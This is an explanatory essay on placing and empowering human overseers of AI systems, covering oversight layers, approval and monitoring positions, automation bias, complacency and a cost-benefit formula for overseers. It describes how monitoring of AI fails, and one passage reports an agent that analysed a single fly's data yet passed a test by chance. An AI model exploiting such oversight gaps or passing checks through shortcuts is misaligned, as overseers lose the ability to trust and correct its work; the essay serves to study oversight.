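# How to place and empower the people who oversee AI systems

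## What an overseer does and where one can stand

An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system and to intervene when its behaviour or output creates a risk of harm. Hospitals, employers and air traffic services use AI systems whose mistakes can cause injury or unfair treatment, and assigning an overseer is one common safeguard. European Union law requires an overseer for the systems it classes as high-risk.

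The fullest recent definition of oversight comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. A colleague who happens to notice a wrong output is useful, but because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has none until it has given somebody the job, trained them for it and fitted the job into its reporting lines. Under this definition, oversight is effective only so far as it makes harm less likely or less severe, so requiring a signature on a form is effective only if the person who signs sometimes prevents harm.

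### The task and the oversight of the task

Gaube and colleagues use the reading of head scans in a hospital as one of their cases. A patient with a suspected stroke or bleed has a CT scan. An AI tool analyses the images, marks suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding inside the skull, flags urgent scans in the queue and drafts a report. A radiologist then reads the scan, corrects any errors in the draft and signs it.

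All of this belongs to what the framework calls the task layer, which consists of the diagnosis, the AI tool, the people who use it, and the protocols and computer systems around them. An oversight layer with the same kinds of parts surrounds the task layer. Its task is to catch the tool's diagnostic errors and the problems the tool brings into the workflow. It includes people such as a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. It may also have software that records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes. Its organisation decides how much time these people get and whom they can call.

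One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist works in the task layer while she diagnoses the patient, and she becomes an overseer when she rejects the tool's finding and reports that the tool keeps making the same mistake. The second role is easy to overlook, and a department that budgets time only for reading scans effectively leaves none for checking the tool.

An overseer's work consists of monitoring and intervention. Gaube and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the overseer gathers information, assesses the risk, decides what to do, acts, and then observes the effect. Deciding to do nothing is also a legitimate outcome. Monitoring can fail because the relevant sign never reaches the overseer, because she doesn't notice it, or because she misreads it. Intervention can fail because she lacks the permission, skill or willingness to act, or because no action available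 to her at that moment would reduce the risk.

Gaube and colleagues argue that one layer of oversight is seldom enough and propose at least three. In the head-CT case, the layers differ in who watches, what those people can see and how much they can change.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch, and when | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | The tool's flags, scores and draft text for each scan, continuously | Override or ignore the output, look again at a region, change the reading order, ask for a second opinion |
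| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports; weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Recalibrate or retrain the tool, redesign its alerts, limit it to certain patients, suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, notices of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose; at periodic audits and after serious incidents | Demand retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

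Oversight needs more than one layer because the overseers at each layer miss something. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool begins to miss small bleeds in the new images. The radiologist on duty sees one such scan on Tuesday and perhaps another the following week, and each looks like an isolated error. Somebody has to count overrides across hundreds of scans to find the pattern, but that count comes too late for Tuesday's patient, whom only the radiologist could have helped. So overseers at different layers have to share what they see, and the radiologist needs a way to report a fault that she cannot fix herself.

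Adding people does not automatically make a system safer, though. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found that formally designating two overseers created a risk that neither would take responsibility. They also tried the template on air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, and in each case it made clear who was responsible for what. These results are a reason to use the template for planning, but they do not yet show that hospitals or employers who fill it in catch more errors.

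### Taking over, catching errors, doing better together

Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which the framework ranks by how much they demand.

The least demanding is handover, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The radiologist reads a scan unaided if it never reaches the server that runs the tool, or if the patient moved so much that the image falls below the minimum quality. Here the failure is often obvious. The radiologist needs to understand the situation correctly when she takes over and be able to do the job.

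An overseer has to do more to detect errors, because the system gives no sign that anything is wrong. The tool may mark a harmless calcification as a bleed, or give a low score to a scan that shows a real bleed. The radiologist has to notice the error, judge whether to override the tool, and have an override that works. Whether she can do so depends partly on her and partly on how visible the error is.

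The most demanding standard is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where person and machine together perform better than either would alone. To achieve it, the overseer must correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones standing, which is harder than detecting errors. As an invented example, suppose a tool flags 95 of 100 scans that show a bleed. The radiologist, who would have found 90 by herself, finds 3 of the 5 that the tool missed but dismisses 4 of its correct flags as false alarms, so the pair finds 94. Although she caught errors and did better with the tool than without it, the hospital would have missed one fewer bleed by acting on every flag. Her four dismissals are false overrides, interventions that replace a correct output, and any assessment of an overseer's value has to subtract them.

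An organisation should know which of these it wants before it appoints anyone. An overseer who must take over in a breakdown needs practice at the task. One who must catch errors also needs information about the tool's weak points, and one who is there for synergy needs to know when to trust the tool.

### Four positions, in order of time

An overseer can act before the system starts, before each of its actions takes effect, while it runs, or afterwards. These four positions combine distinctions from two works. In a talk included in the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished approving an AI system's output from monitoring a system that a person can interrupt. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using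 tools such as a browser, files or a command line. They distinguish what users do before, during and after an agent's run.

**Steering** means setting the system's task, limits and permissions before it starts. The radiology department steers its tool when it decides that the tool will not process scans of patients who have recently had head surgery, a group in which such tools underperform, or decides whether the tool may reorder the queue. With an agent, steering includes limits on which folders it can open and how much it can spend, and guidance such as a plan that the user and the agent revise together. Limits keep working when nobody is watching. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, so people would have to rely more on guardrails set before deployment. But steering only prevents failures that somebody has foreseen.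 Passi and Singh also point to a dilemma in how much guidance to give, since an agent with little guidance has to guess, but a user who spells out everything has done much of the work she wanted to delegate.

With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot act until a person decides or approves. The draft report on a head scan has no effect until the radiologist signs it. Agents work this way when they issue an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action, such as deleting a file. The person has a chance to stop every error before it does damage, but each decision requires their attention, even when nothing is wrong.

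A **human on the loop** watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop or change it. Suppose the hospital lets the tool reorder the queue without a radiologist's approval. The radiologist sees the new order and can move a scan up. If she is absent or busy, the tool's order stands, whereas a system with a human in the loop would wait for her. If the tool gives a low score to a scan with a bleed, the patient moves down the queue and can be harmed by the delay, and nothing on the screen alerts the radiologist.

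**After-the-fact review** means checking records or samples of what the system has already done. The senior radiologist who audits last month's reports does this kind of review. She cannot undo a delay that has hurt a patient, but she can protect later patients. The department should use her findings to change the limits it sets for the tool.

An overseer who reviews only an agent's final outputs can miss serious errors in its method. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct procedure was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used data from a single fly. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the true mean, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and was marked correct. The researchers discovered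 the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. If they had checked only the answer, they would have approved the work and might have gone on trusting an agent that could fail badly on the next set of flies.

### What the person needs in that position

An overseer's position determines when she could act, but not whether she is able to. Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight of agents. The first is knowledge, which means that the overseer understands what the system can do, where it fails and what its controls are for. The second is observation, which means that she can see and interpret enough of what the system does, including intermediate steps. The third is control, the power to direct the system, for instance by limiting its access to data or forbidding certain actions. The fourth is timely intervention, which depends on the other three and means that she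 can pause, correct, reverse or shut down the work before an error compounds.

Passi and Singh remark that a pause button is no help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. A button that suspends the head-CT tool would therefore help the hospital's radiologist only if they could tell what the tool had done and when to suspend it.

- If nobody has told her that the tool does badly on images from the new scanner, she has no reason to press it. That is a lack of knowledge.
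- If the screen shows only the scans that the tool has flagged, a missed bleed gives her nothing to react to. She has the knowledge this time, but no observation.
- If the button switches off the tool for the entire department, she may hesitate to use it over a fault in one group of patients. She needs a finer control, such as excluding that group.
- If she learns of the missed bleed from the ward six hours later, the button still works perfectly and the patient is no better off.

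In each case the hospital can truthfully state that a radiologist has the power to stop the tool.

Buttons without the rest are common, at least among the agent systems that Passi and Singh looked at. They quote OpenAI's assurance, in its 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, that users are always in control because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. Part of their explanation is that developers can add a confirmation prompt more easily than they can design a usable account of what an agent has done. A test they cite of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, shows how hard it is to design such an account. Researchers asked the system which two American cities among the birthplaces of presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and checking their steps would have meant reading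 a 7,230-word log, which few users would do in practice.

The four conditions rest on fieldwork, interviews and earlier scholarship, and Passi and Singh do not measure how much each one adds to an overseer's performance. The list also seems to leave out the overseer's own motives. According to the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, Sarah Sterz and others argue that an overseer needs fitting intentions as well as control over the system and access to the relevant facts. In a busy department, a radiologist may know the tool's faults, see its output and have the power to override it, yet still approve it because her manager counts reports per hour. Gaube and colleagues list such productivity targets among the things that undermine oversight.

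When the conditions are missing, the overseer is still responsible. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in this situation, who is better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers encountered much of this before hospitals had AI tools. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens to the human operators of industrial plants and aircraft when automatic controls take over their normal work. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restated her meaning more sharply as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it.

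Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, a more or less arbitrary collection of tasks that includes the hard job of taking over when conditions become abnormal. Meanwhile the automatic system does the routine work through which operators used to keep their skills. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, but after long enough spent only monitoring, the same person may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Something has usually gone wrong already when a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than average even though their skills have declined from lack of practice.

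Knowledge fades along with manual skill. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no such preparation. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

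In radiology, the argument applies most strongly when the tool clears apparently normal scans without a human reading them. The radiologist then sees mostly difficult or doubtful images, and no longer regularly sees the ordinary ones she learned to compare abnormal ones against. If she still reads every scan herself before looking at the tool's output, she keeps much of her practice, but the hospital saves less of her time. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a central dilemma of AI oversight, because using the system can weaken the expertise people need to oversee it.

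Bainbridge was just as doubtful about monitoring. She held that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so an alarm is needed, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Forcing operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Researchers now use three terms for these weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself, as when a radiologist looks less closely at a scan because the tool has not flagged it. Complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has been reliable so far. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them.

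The plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it does the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no operator, however alert, can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for the head-CT tool, since a radiologist with enough time can look at the same image and reach her own view. It is closer to the truth for an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a few minutes, or for any system whose answers its overseer could not have worked out herself.

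Bainbridge suggested two modest remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator. A radiology department could similarly have its staff read some scans with the tool switched off. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. However, a hospital whose tool hardly ever fails will find the cost of such practice difficult to justify.

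## Deciding whether a human overseer will reduce harm

An organisation whose AI system makes harmful errors can assign somebody to catch them, restrict the system to cases it handles well, or decide not to use it. Legislators and managers often choose the overseer without weighing the alternatives. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) found that existing law regularly places people in automated decision processes without ensuring that they can do what lawmakers expect. Crootof and colleagues call one version of this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, in which a policymaker notices that an algorithm does something badly and adds a person to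 make up for it. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

Whether a human overseer reduces harm depends on a few quantities that an organisation can estimate by testing. Even rough guesses may be enough to expose a bad plan.

### Harm averted and harm added

Four terms describe the overseer's effect on the system's decisions:

- *e*, the error rate, is the share of the system's decisions that are harmful errors.
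- *d*, the catch rate, is the share of those errors that the overseer detects.
- *t* is the chance that her intervention, once she has detected an error, comes in time and works.
- *f*, the false-override rate, is the share of correct decisions that she replaces or blocks.

A fraction *e* of all decisions are errors. The overseer detects *e·d* and actually prevents *e·d·t*. The remaining decisions, a fraction 1 − *e*, were correct, and she spoils a share *f* of them. If an error costs *C* and a false override costs *K*, her net value per decision is

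*V* = *e·d·t·C* − (1 − *e*)·*f·K*

A hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 2%, or 200 errors. An overseer who catches 60% of them detects 120, and if 90% of her interventions work, she averts 108 harms. But if she also overrides only 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 98 harms. If the two kinds of harm are equally serious, she prevents 10 on balance, so 190 people are harmed instead of 200. If she spends a minute on each decision, the organisation pays for about 17 hours of work for each harm avoided on balance.

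Even a 1% false-override rate matters, because the overseer sees 49 correct decisions for every error she could catch. In the table, one term changes at a time while the others keep their original values.

| Change | Harms averted | Harms added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 98 | 10 |
| Error rate falls to 1% | 54 | 99 | −45 |
| Error rate rises to 5% | 270 | 95 | 175 |
| Catch rate falls to 40% | 72 | 98 | −26 |
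| Catch rate rises to 80% | 144 | 98 | 46 |
| Half of interventions work | 60 | 98 | −38 |
| All interventions work | 120 | 98 | 22 |
| False overrides fall to 0.5% | 108 | 49 | 59 |
| False overrides rise to 2% | 108 | 196 | −88 |

The error-rate rows are probably the least intuitive. If an update halves the system's errors and the overseer works exactly as before, she now does more harm than good. In this example, that happens once the error rate falls below about 1.8%, so an organisation that was right to appoint her may need to reconsider after an update.

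People easily forget *t* because they tend to assume that an error is harmless once somebody has found it. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway, so even if his account is true, catching the errors achieved nothing. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways such arrangements fail and concludes that many are out of the human's control.

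The terms also affect one another. An instruction to be more suspicious may raise the catch rate from 60% to 80%, but if it also raises the false-override rate from 1% to 2%, the net gain of 10 becomes a loss of 52. The catch rate also changes over time. Spatola reports that people in his experiments came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

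An error and a false override seldom do equal harm, and the difference can outweigh every other factor. If a missed bleed on a head scan does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary second look, the overseer in the original example prevents a net harm equal to 982 second looks instead of 10. If a false override does twice as much harm as an error, she does more harm than good. The two harms may also fall on different people. In a system that flags benefit fraud, an error can deprive an honest claimant of her rent, while a false override lets a fraudulent claim through at the taxpayer's expense. Somebody has to decide how to weigh these harms against each other, and the formula only makes that decision visible.

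### The alternatives on the same scale

Suppose the same organisation's staff could decide all 10,000 cases without the system, and would get 3%, or 300, wrong. Suppose also that the system makes 110 of its errors in a group of 1,000 unusual cases and 90 in the other 9,000. The staff would get 5% of the unusual cases wrong.

The system causes 200 harms without an overseer and 190 with one. If the organisation instead gives the unusual cases to the staff, it can expect 50 errors in those cases and 90 in the rest, 140 in all. A manager who compares the overseen system only with the unaided staff will correctly report 110 fewer harms but miss this better arrangement. If the staff got only 0.8% of all cases wrong, the best choice would be to do without the system.

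Restriction works only if the organisation can identify the unusual cases beforehand and has enough competent people to decide them. But it can check both conditions before it commits itself.

### Green's case against oversight by default

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made by an algorithm alone. Others require that officials keep their discretion or that oversight be "meaningful".

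Green objects that such policies have little empirical support. People follow algorithmic advice when it is wrong, ignore it when it is right, and judge the accuracy of predictions poorly. In the terms above, *d* is lower and *f* higher than the policies assume. He argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed or controversial tools and lets agencies and vendors escape accountability for the harm those tools cause.

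This second argument changes the baseline. The formula measures what the overseer adds to a system already in use. But if an agency buys the system because it will have an overseer, the overseen system should be compared with what the agency would have done otherwise. Suppose its caseworkers, deciding alone, would have made 150 harmful errors in the 10,000 cases, while the overseen system makes 190. The overseer has averted ten more harms than she has caused, but the decision to rely on her has still led to 40 more harmful errors than the caseworkers would have made.

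Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all for this kind of decision and produce empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Green calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

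Some replies dispute how bad the evidence on human oversight is. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to cases of operators catching automated systems' errors, although it also finds that training overseers or showing them confidence scores has inconsistent benefits. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that researchers still debate the evidence on over-reliance and under-reliance. These replies weaken the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. They do much less to weaken the case for requiring agencies to prove that their oversight works, since an agency whose overseers catch errors should be able to show it.

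Laux accepts that the remedy lies in institutional design. He proposes building distrust of the overseer into the role, as democracies do with officeholders, through principles such as justification, periodic mandates and collective decisions. Crootof and colleagues are also more hopeful than Green. Drawing on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, they argue that regulators can make such arrangements work if they regulate the whole system of people and machines and stop concentrating on one individual's decision.

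Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, contrasts the urge to require a human in the loop with what she regards as significant evidence that automation is effective in health care, transport, finance and other high-stakes fields. If she is right, Green's rule also does harm, because while the agency gathers its proof, people continue to suffer the errors of unaided officials, who never had to prove their own accuracy. A fairer version of the rule would require the agency to report the error rate of its present procedure alongside that of the system, with and without the overseer. This would keep Green's central demand for evidence before adoption without favouring the status quo.

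### What experiments have found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so zero means no difference.

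On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). To judge an overseer's net value, a buyer needs the comparison with the AI alone, because the comparison with people alone will make the partnership look successful. The result against the AI alone depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat the better partner by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54.

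One experiment in the sample tested different tasks with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying birds, people alone reached 81% and people working with the AI 90%, seventeen points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, but an organisation can easily start by checking whether its prospective overseers do the task better than the system.

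The type of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did somewhat better (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Most oversight is a choice between fixed options, to approve or reject.

These averages should not be applied mechanically. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are a better guide to a human in the loop than to someone who monitors a system and can stop it. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the factors the analysis examined did not fully explain the variation. Finally, average accuracy treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues say that in radiology or bail decisions it may be right to include a person who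 lowers average accuracy if she prevents rare but very serious mistakes. The formula allows for this through *C*, but an organisation that relies on this argument should check that its overseer catches those mistakes.

Newer AI systems have not clearly changed the picture. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the losses were disappearing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since covered experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the rest did not include a measurement of the AI alone and so cannot show whether the person added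 anything to it.

Combinations of people and AI came closer to the better partner, or surpassed it, when the two divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. This favours giving people the parts they do better over having them redo every decision. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. The newer result is an association that other features of the experiments might explain. It also depends on an automated pipeline that the researchers checked by hand on only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed errors.

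### When a person cannot do the job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that Sarah Sterz and others require an overseer to have control over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. An organisation can often supply what an overseer lacks through training or better tools. Where it can't, it should restrict the system or not use it.

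Speed is the most obvious obstacle. If a decision causes damage before the overseer can read the screen, *t* is close to zero, however good her judgement is.

An overseer may also have no independent way of knowing the right answer. A caseworker who receives a prediction that a family will be in crisis in two years has no outcome to compare it with yet. She can notice that the system has used the wrong address or missed a recent event, but otherwise she can only substitute her own forecast. If that is worse than the system's, her overrides will add harm. The argument that overseers will recognise unusual cases also needs testing. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks when given examples unlike the AI's training data.

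A recruiter who reviews rejected applications one at a time, like the radiologist who sees missed bleeds one at a time, cannot see patterns across cases. She cannot tell that a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, so her employer needs somebody to compare the rejection rates.

Oversight can also be objectionable even where it is possible. Gaube and colleagues note that a person who monitors patients' exchanges with a medical AI system may intrude on their privacy, and some scholars doubt that human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible.

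Finally, intervention may be more dangerous than the errors it is meant to correct. Laux gives the example of aviation, where some manufacturers have built flight systems that can override the pilot's input to prevent human error, while others give the pilot final control. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the overseer of a high-risk AI system should not intervene where this would increase the risks or harm performance. This is difficult because she would have to recognise in the moment that her own correction was the mistake. An organisation that expects harmful interventions to be common should specify beforehand which decisions she may not override.

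## Why people who watch or approve miss errors

The calculations above treated the overseer's catch rate as fixed, but it changes with how steadily the machine has worked, the information she gets from it, how long she has been watching and how rare the machine's errors are. Psychologists have studied these influences for decades, mostly in simulated cockpits and in searches for hidden objects. Their experiments show that people miss errors in plain view, even when they know the machine is fallible.

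### Following a machine's prompts and its silence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong alert or recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarised it for the airline industry, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students flew eight short trials on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in line with their aircraft's symbol and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.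 There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the events, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who looked at the instruments could have avoided all of these errors.

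Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the six false instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Yet the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it, because they did better whenever it was right. An employer who measured only total accuracy would rightly conclude that the aid was worth having. But if the employer also relied on the students to catch the aid's mistakes, the students would miss two in five when the aid was silent and two in three when it gave a false instruction.

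Too much trust in the machine doesn't explain this very well. The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who said it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. People can apparently know that a machine makes mistakes and still leave the checking to it.

Professional pilots behaved much the same way in another simulation that Aviation Today describes. A warning system falsely announced an engine fire during a simulated flight. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. An employer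 therefore learns little about automation bias by asking overseers how they would treat a doubtful recommendation.

### Complacency after steady performance

Complacency develops as a person gets used to a machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether it depends on how consistently the machine performs. Volunteers in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. When the software missed a malfunction, the volunteer had to notice and correct it.

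*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what seems to be the first of its two experiments. Twenty-four adults each worked through twelve ten-minute blocks with 16 malfunctions per block. For some of them, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 of the 16 or 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. A green "OK" light stayed on when the software missed a malfunction, so only the pointer on the gauge showed that something was wrong.

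From the second block onwards, people with the alternating software detected significantly more of its failures than people with the constant software. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low. In the last two blocks the experimenters switched the software off, and the constant-software group improved but did not catch up.

The quality of the constant software made no significant difference to how well people caught its failures. People whose software missed 7 malfunctions in every block did about as poorly as people whose software missed 2. The volunteers seem to have formed a fixed view of the software early on and stopped revising it, rather than checking the worse software more closely. The groups were small, though, so the study could have missed a real difference. Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest that complacency could impair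 performance after a total failure even if the software had been at least 99% reliable, a level they did not test.

Complacency also depended on what else people had to do. In the 1993 paper, volunteers whose only task was to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was constant. Volunteers could do the checking, but they dropped it first when they also had two other tasks. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the experimenters told people to focus on tracking and fuel management while remaining responsible for whatever the software missed. Many employers in effect give their staff the same instruction.

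### Watching for something rare

An overseer of a good system spends most of her time looking at correct decisions. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested how rarity alone affects a search. People looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. When tools were rare, they often missed the ones that were there. Wolfe and colleagues called their performance "disturbingly inaccurate" and warned that people searching for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms might make the same errors.

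This low-prevalence effect can be large. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% of targets or more when at most one picture in ten contains one. In ordinary laboratory searches, half or all of the pictures contain a target. Targets are much rarer in breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

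People also seem to adjust separately to how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the gap. An overseer has the same difficulty. A system with an error rate of 2% may have twenty kinds of error, each occurring once in a thousand decisions, and she may never have seen some of them.

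Researchers disagree about why searchers miss rare targets. One explanation is that searchers become readier to answer "nothing there" when that answer is nearly always right, which psychologists call a criterion shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools experiments on this shift. Another explanation is that people respond too quickly out of habit, since searchers in some experiments caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches with targets in 10% and in 50% of the pictures, and attributes the misses mainly to wandering attention. Its 60 participants came from the general population, so trained inspectors may differ.

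The vigilance decrement, in which people miss more the longer they watch, is a separate problem from missing errors because they are rare. The classic experiments on the decrement used brief signals that disappeared, whereas a scan or an approval prompt stays on the screen until the person moves on. Someone who isn't tired can still miss a rare error in the first minute of checking scans or prompts. A long shift can make such misses more likely, and the two effects are often hard to separate outside the laboratory.

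The low-prevalence effect further reduces an overseer's value as errors become rarer. In the earlier example, halving the system's error rate led to a net loss of 45 even though the overseer still caught 60% of the errors. If rarity lowers her catch rate to 40%, she averts only 36 harms while adding 99, and the loss grows to 63. The better the system becomes, the less an organisation should rely on a catch rate measured when errors were common.

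Software that sorts cases can also change how often a reviewer encounters errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when an AI tool groups scans by expected risk, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call a scan suspicious, because cancer is more common in one list than in another.

### How far experience protects

Training and experience reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that even trained radiologists and airport screeners are prone to miss rare targets. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher in this field suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in breast screening, though this is a rough extrapolation from an experiment with specially chosen cases.

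The best-known experiment on automation bias among medical specialists is by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

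| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested a wrong rating, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch said his team had expected wrong suggestions to sway beginners but was surprised that they also swayed highly experienced radiologists.

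These figures compare ratings made with right suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones, and do not show how the same radiologists would have rated the images with no suggestion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI product did not exist, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced specialists, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how often its own specialists will be misled.

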